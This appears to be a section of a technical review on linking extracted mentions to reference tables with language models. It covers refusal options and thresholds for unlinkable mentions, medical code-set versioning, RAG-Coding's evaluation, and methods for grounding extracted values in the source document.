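The cheapest remedy is one more option on the candidate list. Polat and colleagues gave their models the option "None of the candidates" and measured how well they used it when the right Wikipedia entry wasn't among the 16 shown:

| Language model | Retriever | Cases with no right candidate | Share of those cases caught | Share of refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
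| GPT-5.4-mini | BM25 | 9.6% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 9.6% | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | BM25 | 9.6% | 31.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | BM25 | 9.6% | 55.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Trained embedding model | 4.9% | 35.0% | 59.1% |

So the option helps, but GPT-5.4-mini still chose a wrong entry in more than half of the cases where it should have refused. It did worse with the embedding model's closely related candidates.

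All the missing entries in this test existed in Wikipedia, but the retriever had failed to find them. The model's input is much the same when an entry doesn't exist, so the results probably carry over to some extent. The two cases need different responses, though, so after a refusal the software should search again with other words and report a gap in the table only if that search also fails.

Polat and colleagues also report a score that gives credit for correct refusals. On this score, BM25 with GPT-5.4-mini reaches 90.7% and slightly overtakes the embedding model. The score is a poor way to compare retrievers, because a retriever that never found the right entry would score 100% if paired with a model that always refused.

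Asking about refusal separately can work better. Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, linked names in 19th- and 20th-century texts to Wikidata. One version used a single prompt to choose an entry or none. The other first asked whether any candidate was an exact match, and asked the model to choose only if the answer was yes. The change in F1 from adding the separate question depended on how many mentions were unlinkable, meaning that the table had no correct entry for them:

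| Collection | Unlinkable mentions | Change in F1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| NewsEye, newspapers | 43% | German +6.8, French +5.4, Finnish +3.9, Swedish +1.4 |
| MHERCL, music periodicals | 29% | Italian +1.3, English 0 |
| HIPE-2020, newspapers | 26% | English +5.1, French −1.3, German −2.8 |
| AJMC, commentaries on Greek classics | 2% | English −2.6, German −3.6, French −6.5 |

Santini and colleagues conclude that models favour an existing candidate unless a separate prompt raises the option of refusing. The results at the two ends of the table support this, but those for HIPE-2020 are mixed, and each result comes from a single run. A separate prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. On the Swedish texts, Gemma 3 27B identified only 18% of the unlinkable mentions.

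### Setting a threshold

Software can also refuse on the model's behalf, by rejecting any link whose score falls below a threshold. Suppose a set of documents contains 1,000 mentions, of which 200 are unlinkable, and the system would link the other 800 correctly. A threshold that rejects 80% of the unlinkable mentions and 5% of the rest gives:

| | Linked | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 unlinkable mentions | 40 false links | 160 |
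| 800 linkable mentions | 760 correct links | 40 good links lost |

Without the threshold, there would be 200 false links, and 80% of all links would be correct. The threshold raises that share to 95% but also removes 40 correct links.

The same threshold looks much worse if only 20 of the 1,000 mentions are unlinkable. It then prevents 16 false links and loses 49 good ones. Let $u$ be the share of mentions that are unlinkable, $d$ the share of those that the threshold rejects, and $f$ the share of linkable mentions that it rejects. If a false link does $c$ times as much harm as a missing one, the threshold is worth having when:

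$$u \, d \, c > (1-u)\, f$$

With $d = 0.80$ and $f = 0.05$, the break-even point is 5.9% unlinkable mentions if a false link and a missed link are equally harmful. It falls to 2.0% if a false link is three times as harmful. A hospital that sends codes straight into a diagnostic tool should therefore reject more links than one that has a clerk review them.

Finding a threshold that performs this well is difficult, because a similarity score isn't a probability of being right. In *Reveal the Unknown*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) tuned a threshold for each of five collections, and the best values ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Some wrong links would pass even the highest of these thresholds. For example, one mention was of an asteroid named Davidskillman, which wasn't in the table, and the closest entry, "DAVID", scored 0.98.

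Closely related entries are a more serious problem than odd ones like this. *GenOM* reports that a language model accepted biperiden hydrochloride and biperiden as the same thing. The first is a salt of the second, and both have definitions about treating the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. If a table listed only one of them, a wrong match to the other would be hard to detect from a similarity score or a definition.

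### Training a detector

Dong and colleagues' own system, BLINKout, learns to recognize mentions that have no entry in the table. An embedding search first returns a list of candidates. The system then replaces the last candidate with an artificial entry that means "not in the table", and a reranker scores them all. Because the training data includes mentions labelled as unlinkable, the system learns a vector for the artificial entry, which can then outrank real entries.

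They tested it on clinical notes with human labels, on three versions of a collection of biomedical abstracts, and on Wikipedia articles. To create unlinkable mentions in the abstracts, they deleted 10% or 20% of the table's entries at random or used an older release of the table. These are the F1 scores for detecting unlinkable mentions:

| Collection | Unlinkable | Hand-written rules | Threshold | BLINKout, same base model as the threshold | BLINKout, tuned |
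|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 32% | 88.5% | 75.3% | 86.6% | 90.9% |
| Abstracts, 20% of entries deleted | 21% | 76.7% | 53.4% | 64.7% | 79.8% |
| Abstracts, 10% of entries deleted | 8% | 52.5% | 34.8% | 42.3% | 61.6% |
| Abstracts, older table | 5% | 41.9% | 30.5% | 48.2% | 79.0% |
| Wikipedia articles | 1.5% | 12.2% | 23.8% | 33.0% | 44.9% |

The trained detector beats the threshold on all five collections, even when both use the same base model. On three of them, though, it beats the rules only with a biomedical language model, and on one of those three (the abstracts with 20% of entries deleted) it also needs further tuning.

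The rules treat a mention as unlinkable if none of them finds a match, which rejects far too many mentions. Of 1,988 mentions, 103 had no entry in the older table. The rules caught 101 of these but also rejected about 280 mentions that did have an entry. The tuned detector caught about 75 and wrongly rejected about 12. But few projects will have suitable data for training a detector, because most collections label only the mentions that have an entry.

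Synonyms helped with detecting missing entries as well as with retrieval. Giving BLINKout the table's synonyms raised its F1 from 28.5% to 42.3% on the abstracts with 10% of the table's entries deleted. When a row has only one name, an unfamiliar phrase for it looks much like a phrase for something that isn't in the table.

Some of the labels are questionable, which limits how precisely anyone can measure how systems handle missing entries. One clinical note says that a drug "decreased HR to 95", and the reference answer is Bradycardia, an abnormally slow heart rate. A version of BLINKout was marked wrong for finding no match, but 95 beats per minute isn't slow. In another note, "PEA arrest" is labeled as having no entry, but the threshold method linked it to "Electromechanical dissociation", an older name for pulseless electrical activity (PEA). Santini and colleagues examined 100 of their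 system's counted errors and found that the system's answer was right in 18, mostly cases where the reference wrongly marked the mention as unlinkable.

Newer systems let a language model explore the table before it declines to link a mention. In *UMCR*, Lamarche and Zouag (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B tools to search a medical table repeatedly and view an entry's parents, children and siblings. After 5.3 tool calls on average, the model either chose an entry or unlinked the mention. On four collections, this raised linking F1 by 4 to 12 points over a single search followed by a choice.

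In a final step, the model checks each link against the annotation guidelines, which added another 13 points on one collection and 1 to 7 on the others. Much of the 13-point gain probably came from discarding mentions that shouldn't have been extracted, since the score for finding mentions rose by 12 points in the same step. Lamarche and Zouag don't report how often the model was right to unlink a mention, so it is unclear whether investigating first makes refusals more reliable.

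### Using a broader entry, or asking a person

If the model returns nothing when the table has no exact entry, it discards information that a broader entry could partly record. If the Human Phenotype Ontology had no entry for hyporeflexia, the parent entry, "Reduced tendon reflexes", would still be true of the patient. A narrower entry such as "Hyporeflexia of lower limbs" would not be safe, because it adds a detail that the note doesn't support. Using a parent entry doesn't work when the value itself comes from the table, since the average iron content of all legumes isn't the iron content of lentils.

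Models sometimes choose a broader entry without being told to. In *FlyAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini agents read papers about fruit fly genes and assigned Gene Ontology terms. For one gene, an agent chose "sarcomere", a unit of muscle, where the expert curators had used "Z disc", a structure within it. The right entry was available, so choosing the broader one only lost detail. A system should probably allow a broader entry only after a second search fails, and mark it as broader than the text.

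In another test, Zhang and colleagues hid the right term for 124 gene–term pairs and let the agents describe missing concepts in words. The agents wrote only 49 descriptions for 100 genes, and 6 of those exactly matched a hidden term. On a score that gives partial credit for related terms, the agents got 48.4% on the hidden terms and 55.4% on the rest, so they were mostly choosing related entries in place of the missing ones. These results give little support for letting a model propose new entries without review.

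A human reviewer is the usual last resort. In the threshold example, 200 mentions would go into the review queue, 160 that have no entry in the table and 40 that have one and only need linking. When the reviewer finds the right row for one of the 40, they can add the phrase to the index as a synonym, which fixes the problem for later documents too.

Reviewers don't always agree on whether an entry is missing. In the adverse drug event study, one mapper found no match for 27 terms and the other found none for 58. They settled 139 disagreements of all kinds by discussion. A second reviewer is probably worthwhile for difficult terms.

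None of these methods detects an empty attribute or a lack of earlier records. When an attribute is empty, the link is still correct, so software has to check for the blank separately. When a manufacturer has no earlier records, Groß and Heidrich's product-record system uses similar products from other companies instead, so the prompt still contains guidance and nothing indicates that the manufacturer's own records were missing. The software could flag these cases for review, since it can identify which manufacturer the guidance came from.

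## What happens when the table changes?

Every reference table is published in dated releases, or versions, and a code is correct only relative to one of them. The next release fills some gaps in the table and makes some previously correct codes incorrect. A system can therefore find a mention, link it to the best entry it has, and still record an unusable code.

### How fast tables move

ICD-10-CM changes every October and sometimes again in April. CPT (Current Procedural Terminology), the set of codes that US doctors use to bill for their services, changes every January, and SNOMED CT changes every month. The US-GAAP taxonomy also has a new release each year. Recent medical releases made these changes:

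| Table | Release | Added | Retired | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10-CM, diagnoses | October 2025 | 487 | 28 | 38 |
| ICD-10-CM, diagnoses | October 2026 | 190 | 30 | 4 |
| ICD-10-PCS, hospital procedures | October 2026 | 103 | 38 | 3 |
| CPT | January 2026 | 288 | 84 | 46 |
| CPT | January 2027 | 299 | 80 | 74 |
| SNOMED CT, entries mapped to ICD-10 | June 2026 | 181 | 175 | 77 |
| SNOMED CT, entries mapped to ICD-10 | July 2026 | 84 | 54 | 58 |

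The ICD-10-CM counts come from the American Hospital Association (AHA) and ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*. The procedure counts come from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes CPT, counts 453 changes for 2027, up from 418 for 2026. The last two rows come from SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026) and *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026). Those two rows leave out entries with no ICD-10 counterpart, such as body structures, so the full number of changes is higher.

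The October 2026 update affected only about 0.3% of ICD-10-CM codes, but some of those are in constant use. For example, the most common cause of heel pain used to have one code and now has three, depending on which foot hurts (Physicians Practice, *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims*, 2026).

HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* (2026), a software vendor's comparison of the official files, counts 74,879 usable codes after the update. That implies 74,719 before it, the same number as in the list that Xu and Bouyarmane used to test constrained decoding. A decoder that still used that list would block all 190 new codes and permit 30 that are no longer usable, causing errors that constrained decoding is supposed to prevent.

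### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | Likely error with an old index |
|---|---|---|
| New entry | Lynch syndrome gets its own code, QA1.71 | An older, broader code |
| Retired entry | SNOMED CT drops "End-stage renal disease" | A code that is no longer active |
| Split entry | Z68.1 becomes Z68.18 and Z68.19 | A code that is now only a heading |
| Redefined entry | Z68.54 keeps its code but covers fewer children | A valid code with the wrong meaning |
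| New rules of use | The April 2026 update to ICD-10-CM | Valid codes in the wrong order or combination |

Retired entries don't always have a clear successor. In June 2026, SNOMED International replaced "End-stage renal disease" with "Chronic kidney disease stage 5", so software can swap the codes. It also retired "Gender identity disorder" and listed two possible replacements, gender dysphoria and gender incongruence. Choosing between them requires the patient's record. Twelve entries for patients awaiting a procedure have no replacement, because SNOMED International now considers them administrative.

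When a code is split into more specific ones, the old code can still pass a membership check. HCC Buddy found that 15 of the 30 ICD-10-CM codes that CMS counts as deleted are still in the file as headings. One is Z68.1, which used to record an adult body mass index (BMI) of 19.9 or less. It is now the heading for Z68.18 (18.4 or less) and Z68.19 (18.5 to 19.9). Software therefore has to check whether a code is usable as well as whether it exists.

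A redefined entry is harder to notice. According to AAPC, an association of medical coders, Z68.54 covered every child whose BMI was at or above the 95th percentile for their age until the 2025 edition, which limited it to those below 120% of that percentile. The code is now wrong for a child at 130%, even though it is still valid.

An update can change the right answer even if it changes no codes. According to Electronic Health Reporter, the April 2026 update to ICD-10-CM changed how coders decide which code comes first and which codes can appear together, but it didn't add, delete or revise any diagnosis codes.

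### Three dates that should agree

Whether a system uses the right version of the table depends on the document's date, the release date of the table in its index, and the language model's training cutoff, which ideally would all agree.

The document's date determines which version of the table applies. For US diagnosis codes, Physicians Practice says this is the date of service for outpatients and the date of discharge for inpatients, with no grace period. A patient who entered hospital on September 28, 2026 and left on October 3 therefore needs codes from the new edition, no matter when someone processes the record.

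Developers can match the index exactly to a document's date, but they can rarely do the same for the model, because one model may process records from many years. Its training data may include the old definition of Z68.54 but not QA1.71. The practical solution is to take the code from the table, so that the model's training date matters less.

Suppose a clinic note from September 15, 2026 records malnutrition and a BMI of 17.9, and the clinic doesn't process it until November, when the index holds the October edition. The retriever finds Z68.18, and the model chooses it. The code is wrong because it didn't exist on the day of the visit, even though it is in the table, fits the words best, and is supported by the note.

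| Date of visit | Edition in the index | Code for a BMI of 17.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2026 | Before October 2026 | Z68.1 | Correct |
| September 15, 2026 | October 2026 | Z68.18 | The code didn't exist yet |
| October 15, 2026 | Before October 2026 | Z68.1 | The code is now only a heading |
| October 15, 2026 | October 2026 | Z68.18 | Correct |

Software could correct the second row without rereading the note, since anyone with a BMI of 18.4 or less also has a BMI of 19.9 or less. The third row is harder because Z68.1 could become either of the new codes. The software would need the BMI itself, which is a good reason to store the extracted words or number next to the code.

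This kind of mismatch is easy to miss around the time a table changes. On September 30, 2026, the day before the new edition took effect, HCC Buddy's lookup tool still used the April edition. The company told users to check which period each result came from.

### Keeping an index for each release

The obvious remedy is to keep the old indexes and choose one for each document. The Herculean benchmark, by Peng and colleagues, does this by pairing filings with taxonomy releases. Its 50 filings cover fiscal years 2021 to 2024, and an agent auditing an older filing is given the concepts and relations that applied to it. The fiscal year alone would not reliably identify the right release, because companies often file their report for one year during the next.

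Peng and colleagues compared agents and models under this arrangement, but didn't compare matched releases with mismatched ones, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many errors the pairing prevents.

Clinical notes don't name a table version, so software has to work it out from the date of service or discharge. If the date is missing, it is probably safest to send the record to a person.

A system that translates codes from one table to another has more versions to track. The US National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition*, lists the September 25, 2026 release of a map to Orphanet's catalogue of rare diseases. The map depends on the July edition of SNOMED CT, although the August and September editions were already available. An entry first added in August would have no counterpart in the map. SNOMED CT's own map to ICD-10, the World Health Organization's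 classification, uses the 2016 version.

### Giving the model current rules

Keeping the right version helps only if the system consults it, including the rules for using the codes. RAG-Coding, which Gan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Medical Coding with Structured External Knowledge*, introduced in May, gives a language model both the official ICD-10-CM list and the official guidelines. It doesn't require any training and works in four steps:

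1. Propose codes. The model reads a note and writes a list of codes from memory, with a quotation from the note to support each one. The prompt includes the two most similar notes from a training set as examples.
2. Check the codes against the official list. Software retrieves the entries for the proposed codes, the broader codes above them and any attached instructions. The model uses these to revise its list.
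3. Summarise the guidelines. For each remaining code, the model finds the relevant sections through the table of contents and reduces them to the rules that apply to that code.
4. Check the codes against the summaries. The model keeps, removes or replaces each code. If there is no guideline for a code, it keeps it.

For step 2, Gan and colleagues turned the code list into a graph. Each code is a node, and labelled edges connect it to broader codes, synonyms and instructions. An edge can mark two codes as mutually exclusive or show which of two codes must come first. The April 2026 update changed such relations, so it could change the graph's edges even though an ordinary index of codes and descriptions would stay the same.

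The guidelines run to over 100 pages, and a rule about a code can be outside that code's own chapter. For example, the code for a high blood pressure reading, R03.0, is in the chapter on symptoms, but the rule against using it for patients with a definite diagnosis of hypertension is in the chapter on circulatory diseases. So the model searches the whole table of contents instead of going straight to the code's own chapter.

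Gan and colleagues tested RAG-Coding on MDACE, a set of hospital notes with codes from professional coders. The test portion has 116 notes from 61 hospital stays. They compared RAG-Coding with three other language model methods and with PLM-ICD, a classifier that was trained on hospital records and chooses from about 16,000 codes.

With GPT-5, RAG-Coding had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.46 for Code Like Humans, the best rival method that uses a language model. Across five language models, RAG-Coding led its best rival by 3 to 13 points. The classifier scored 0.53, so the two approaches were about equal overall. When limited to the classifier's 16,000 codes, RAG-Coding found more of the right codes (recall of 0.64 against 0.53) but also assigned more wrong ones (precision of 0.48 against 0.54).

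The paper gives weak evidence for its suggestion that RAG-Coding has an advantage on rare codes. The macro-averaged F1 scores in that comparison were 0.31 and 0.30, and each varied by about 0.02 between runs.

An ablation, which tests a system with some of its parts removed, shows where the improvement came from. These results are for GPT-4.1:

| Steps included | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
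| Propose codes from memory | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Propose, then review from memory | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Propose, then check against the code list | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| All four steps | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The model's answers improved only when it had something to check them against. Asking it to review them on its own didn't help, even when it was asked twice.

Gan and colleagues also examined 20 notes by hand. Checking against the code list removed 43 codes, 39 of them correctly. One correct removal was a code for sepsis due to Serratia, when the note named Klebsiella. The four codes removed by mistake were for conditions that the notes mentioned only briefly, such as type 2 diabetes and depression. Checking against the guidelines removed another 19 codes, 17 of them correctly. It also correctly replaced two codes. One was the ordinary code for hypertension, which it replaced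 with a combined code because the patient also had chronic kidney disease.

### Does it adapt to new rules?

To test this, Gan and colleagues had a certified coder go through the MDACE test notes again under the April 2025 guidelines. The result is MDACE-2025. They gave the language model methods the April 2025 code list and, where a method uses them, the guidelines. The classifier kept its older training:

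| System | F1 on MDACE | F1 on MDACE-2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, trained classifier | 0.53 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| Code Like Humans, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| RAG-Coding, GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | +0.02 |
| RAG-Coding, GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | −0.07 |
| RAG-Coding, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| RAG-Coding, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| RAG-Coding, Qwen3 | 0.41 | 0.35 | −0.06 |

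Gan and colleagues conclude that RAG-Coding generalises well to updated guidelines, but this conclusion depends heavily on the results with GPT-5. With the other four models, RAG-Coding scored lower than the classifier on MDACE-2025. With three of those models, its scores also fell more than the classifier's did, even though it had the current rules.

It isn't clear that the classifier's score fell because its rules were out of date, either. If the new rules had made its codes obsolete, its precision should have dropped, but precision rose from 0.54 to 0.62 while recall fell from 0.53 to 0.39. The classifier read the same notes both times, so it presumably gave the same codes. In that case, the number counted as correct rose by about 15%, and its score fell only because there were more codes to find.

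The new annotations average 14.8 codes per hospital stay, up from 11.1. Many of the additions are for symptoms, medical history and allergies. New guidelines may account for some of them, but a more thorough coder could have added others under the old rules.

The agreement figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. MDACE and MDACE-2025 agree at 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. MDACE's original coders agreed at 0.53 before they resolved their differences. So coders who follow the same rules can disagree at least as much as these two datasets do.

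The 2025 guidelines had their clearest effect on procedures. They require support from an operative note, and the number of distinct procedure codes in the test set fell from 43 to 16. But the experiments covered only diagnosis codes, so this change doesn't affect the scores.

A more direct test would be to run RAG-Coding on MDACE-2025 twice, once with the old code list and guidelines and once with the new ones. The difference would show how much the current edition helps. Gan and colleagues report results with only one edition per dataset. Even their MDACE test is slightly mismatched, because they used the April 2022 edition instead of the original 2021 materials, whose table of contents was incomplete.

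### Would it ever propose a new code?

In the ablation, recall was 0.54 after both the first step and the last. The later steps mostly removed wrong codes and did little to find missing ones. In the 20 notes that Gan and colleagues examined, the check against the code list added nothing. The check against the guidelines added ten codes, but only two were right. One of the wrong codes was for a missing kidney, but the patient had a horseshoe kidney. So the model proposed nearly all of the correct codes from memory.

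That is a problem for codes newer than the model. Suppose a note from November 2026 mentions Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer. A model whose training data ends before 2026 was almost certainly not trained on the new code, QA1.71, so it would probably propose an older code for genetic risk. The graph would then supply the older code's entry, the broader codes above it and its instructions. Because QA1.71 is in a new category, it would reach the model only if one of those instructions or a guideline mentioned it.

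A code that has been split has a somewhat better chance of being corrected. If the model proposes I42.0, the old code for dilated cardiomyopathy, the current code list can show that it has become a heading. But the model also needs to see the three new codes below it. Gan and colleagues describe retrieving a code's ancestors but not its children.

MDACE-2025 is a limited test of this weakness. Its notes come from MIMIC-III, a collection of records from hospital stays between 2001 and 2012, so they contain no recently named conditions. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and may have been trained on most of the codes in the April 2025 edition.

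Gan and colleagues considered searching the code list during the first step, but decided against it because the search mostly returned codes the model had already proposed, plus many irrelevant ones. That makes sense for codes the model knows, but not for new ones, which it can't propose. A compromise would be to search only the entries added since the model's training. The October 2025 and October 2026 updates together added 677 ICD-10-CM codes, so this search would have far fewer irrelevant entries to return than a search of all 74,879. Nobody seems to have tested this with RAG-Coding.

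### What upkeep requires

After every release, maintainers have to rebuild the index and everything else they derived from the old table, including embeddings, the graph and the prefix trees for constrained decoding. According to CMS's *October 2026 (2027 File) Update of the International Classification of Diseases* (2026), the agency replaces the whole diagnosis file each year, and the contractors that process Medicare claims check that the date in the file's version number matches the fiscal year.

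Stored guideline summaries also go out of date when a new edition of the guidelines is published. RAG-Coding costs about $0.25 per hospital stay with GPT-4.1, and generating the summaries accounts for 68% of that. Reusing them lowers the cost to about $0.08 until the next edition.

Some updates change the wording of entries without changing any codes. In July 2026, SNOMED International revised over 100 findings so that their formal names use "ethanol". "Alcohol" remains the preferred term because clinicians usually write that. An index of only formal names, like the one Born and colleagues used, could therefore make these entries harder to find. The same release raised the maximum length of a name from 255 characters to 4,096. Three descriptions exceeded the old limit in August, so software that still enforces it would cut them off.

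Keeping the table separate from the rest of the software also helps. CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026) explains that the code files come bundled with claim-checking software, whose installation instructions arrive later. This can delay the new codes, so CMS requires the contractor to be able to install them separately from the software.

Records that already contain retired codes need a map to current ones. CMS publishes a conversion table, which HCAM's *CMS Posts 2026 Disease Classification Update* describes as a list of inactive codes and their replacements. Software can apply a map automatically when an entry has exactly one equivalent replacement. If there are several or none, someone has to reread the record. The software should store the new code beside the original instead of overwriting it, because the original was correct at the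 time and the map may change. SNOMED International reviewed 224 already retired entries for its *SNOMED CT May 2026 International Edition* (2026).

The names of retired entries are still useful. Doctors will go on writing "end-stage renal disease", so the index should list that phrase as a synonym of the replacement if the table doesn't already.

Every extracted code also needs a version stamp. The *SNOMED CT-AU 31 July 2026 release note* (2026) from NCTS, Australia's terminology service, gives an official string that identifies the national edition and ends with the release date. If each record includes such a string, software can find all the codes that came from a particular release. Storing the model's version and the date that determined which table applied also helps a reviewer tell why two similar notes got different codes.

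Finally, developers need regression tests, which rerun documents with known answers to check that an update hasn't broken anything. CMS requires contractors to review, update and test any local rules that contain diagnosis codes. So few codes change in a typical year that a general sample of records would probably miss many of the changes, but the small number also makes targeted tests practical. For each of the 30 ICD-10-CM codes that became unusable in October 2026, a developer could write one test note dated before the changeover and another dated after it.

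The known answers also need to be marked with the table version they follow. If a developer updates the table but keeps last year's answers, the test will mark correct new codes as errors. Relabelling is expensive, so Gan and colleagues did it only for MDACE's test set. RAG-Coding's first step retrieves example notes that still have their original labels, so the model starts from examples that follow the old rules, even with the 2025 code list and guidelines.

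## What if the document, the table and the model's memory disagree?

Even the right version of a table can conflict with the document. Suppose a research paper gives a metal sample's density as 10,472 kg/m³, a handbook lists a density 2% higher, and the language model produces a third figure from memory. The record extracted from the paper should keep the paper's figure, because the sample may have been porous or impure, and the paper's other results depend on that figure.

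If a document misspells a drug name, the extracted record should use the table's spelling. For example, if a clinical note lists "metforman", the record should hold "metformin", because that is the drug the doctor meant.

### A rule for each kind of field

| Field | What the document provides | What the table provides | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, such as a measured density | The value | At most, a plausible range | Keep the document's value and flag it |
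| Linked, such as a drug name | The meaning | The standard name and identifier | Use the table's name and store the original words |
| Table-supplied, such as the iron in lentils | The food and the amount | The iron per 100 g | Use the table's number, unless the document reports its own measurement |

The model's memory shouldn't supply the value for any of these fields. It is still useful for interpreting abbreviations and noticing mistakes. If a note gives a body temperature of 73.0 °C, the writer probably swapped the digits of 37.0, but the system should send the value to a reviewer instead of changing it.

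Correcting a name is safe only when one table entry clearly fits best. If a garbled word could be either hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, or hydroxyzine, which relieves itching, choosing between them requires more evidence, such as the reason for the prescription.

Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Papers to Property Tables*, built a similar order of priority into a workflow for experiments on shocked metals. Each record has 37 fields, including spall strength, the tension at which a shock wave tears the metal apart from inside. Gemini 3 Pro fills each field from the best source available in the paper:

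1. A value reported in the text or a table
2. A value calculated from other reported values
3. A value read off a graph

For example, one paper gives a density of 10,472 kg/m³ and a bulk sound speed of 3,140 m/s, but not the bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression. The workflow calculates it:

$$B = \rho_0 c_b^2 = 10{,}472 \times 3{,}140^2 \approx 103 \text{ GPa}$$

If a paper reports the bulk modulus, the record keeps the reported value and the calculated one is only a check. When the two differ by more than a user-set tolerance, the workflow flags the entry and logs both sources. Using the handbook density from the earlier example would make the calculated modulus 2% too high, even though the formula is right.

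On 30 papers, accuracy was 94.9% for reported values, 92.0% for calculated ones and 83.5% for those read off graphs, which supports the order of priority. A blank counts as correct if the paper doesn't give the value, so some of the accuracy comes from leaving fields empty.

### When a retrieved value displaces the right one

A rule about which source to use doesn't help if the model still picks up the wrong value, as sometimes happened when guidance from earlier product records turned right answers into wrong ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes a similar problem in a system that answers questions about company filings. Software extracts facts from the filings into a ledger, where each row holds a number and details such as the company, metric and year. For each question, it retrieves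 ledger rows and passages from the filings. In one case, it retrieved a row about a similar company alongside the right evidence, and the model used that company's number.

That happened on only one question. The longer prompts were a bigger problem. The new retriever missed the evidence on 35 questions, compared with 69 for an ordinary embedding search. But accuracy fell from 39.2% to 37.4%, because the model more often failed to turn the mixture of tables and ledger rows into a usable answer.

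Accuracy rose to 49.1% when the model wrote Python code to calculate the answer from the retrieved values. The hallucination rate was 1.2%, compared with 4.1% for the original search without code. The percentages imply a test of about 171 questions, so the drop is only from seven hallucinated answers to two.

If a ledger row contradicts the original passage, the code-writing model discards the row and works from the passage. This rule makes sense because the ledger is only a copy of what the filings contain. It would be wrong for a code system such as SNOMED CT, where the table defines what each code means.

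### When the model misreads the table

A model can also get the answer wrong when the right table entry is in the prompt and nothing contradicts it. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model. They asked Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 5,000 questions about films. Each prompt included the answer among 20 facts, written as short lines such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". They counted an answer as a hallucination if it didn't roughly match the correct one.

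They took two measurements as the model wrote each answer. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. It compares the attention on the facts that connect the question to the answer ($\alpha_S$) with the attention on everything else ($\alpha_{\bar{S}}$). The other compares the model's internal representation of each answer token ($\mathbf{h}_t$) with that of the most similar relevant fact ($\mathbf{g}_i$):

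$$\text{concentration} = \operatorname{mean}(\alpha_S - \alpha_{\bar{S}}), \qquad \text{alignment} = \operatorname{mean}_t \max_i \cos(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{g}_i)$$

Li and colleagues interpret low alignment as a sign that the model has drifted away from the supplied facts and back to what it memorised in training. They split the answers into four groups and repeated the test on questions that require two facts and on questions about tables:

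| Concentration | Alignment | Wrong, one-fact questions | Wrong, two-fact questions | Wrong, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

The group with broad attention and high alignment made the fewest errors in every test, but the role of attention is otherwise unclear. On one-fact questions, the groups differed very little in attention. The concentration scores imply that about 88% of attention went to the connecting facts in the "high" groups and 85% in the "low" ones. The gap was much wider on tables, at about 89% in the "high" groups and 62% to 76% in the "low" ones.

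The last column matters most for reference tables, and the model got more than 80% of the answers in that column wrong in every group. The study included no models with more than 7 billion parameters, and current models are much stronger.

The evidence that memory causes these errors is also indirect, because the study measures correlations. A more direct test would be to ask the model the same questions without the supplied facts and check whether it gives the same wrong answers.

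Li and colleagues used the two measurements to train a hallucination detector. Given one wrong answer and one right one, it gives the wrong one a higher hallucination score about 83% of the time for Llama 2 and 85% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 69% and 50% for the best alternative method. However, both measurements start from the facts that lead to the correct answer, and a working extraction system doesn't know which facts those are. They also require access to the model's internals, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

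### Tying a value to the document

A check that works with any model is to require a quotation for every value. Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SafePassage*, do this in three steps:

1. Quote. The language model writes each value together with a passage copied from the document.
2. Align. Software finds the stretch of the document that best matches the quotation, and rejects the value if the match is too poor.
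3. Score. A second model judges whether the matching passage supports the value.

An exact search wouldn't work for the second step because language models don't copy perfectly. They correct scanning errors and misspellings, leave out words and occasionally translate. The best model in the test, OpenAI's o4-mini, altered about 5% of its quotations, and Llama 4 Scout altered 42%. SafePassage therefore calculates the share of characters that match:

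$$s = \frac{M}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the best alignment and $M$ is the number of matching characters. A quotation with 31 matches out of 35 scores 0.886, above the minimum of 0.6.

This threshold is too lenient to catch small errors in numbers. If the document contains "june 19, 2013" and the model quotes "june 18, 2013", 12 of the 13 characters match. The third step can still catch the error because the scorer is given the document's text, not the model's quote.

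Barrow and colleagues tested SafePassage on Canadian refugee decisions, from which nine language models extracted dates, judges, organisations and other details. They compared several scorers:

| Scorer | Share of its flags that were right | Share of hallucinations it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model | 31.9% | 21.0% |
| The same model, trained on 500 human labels | 95.0% | 72.4% |
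| The same model, trained on about 40,000 machine labels, then the human ones | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8% | 78.2% |

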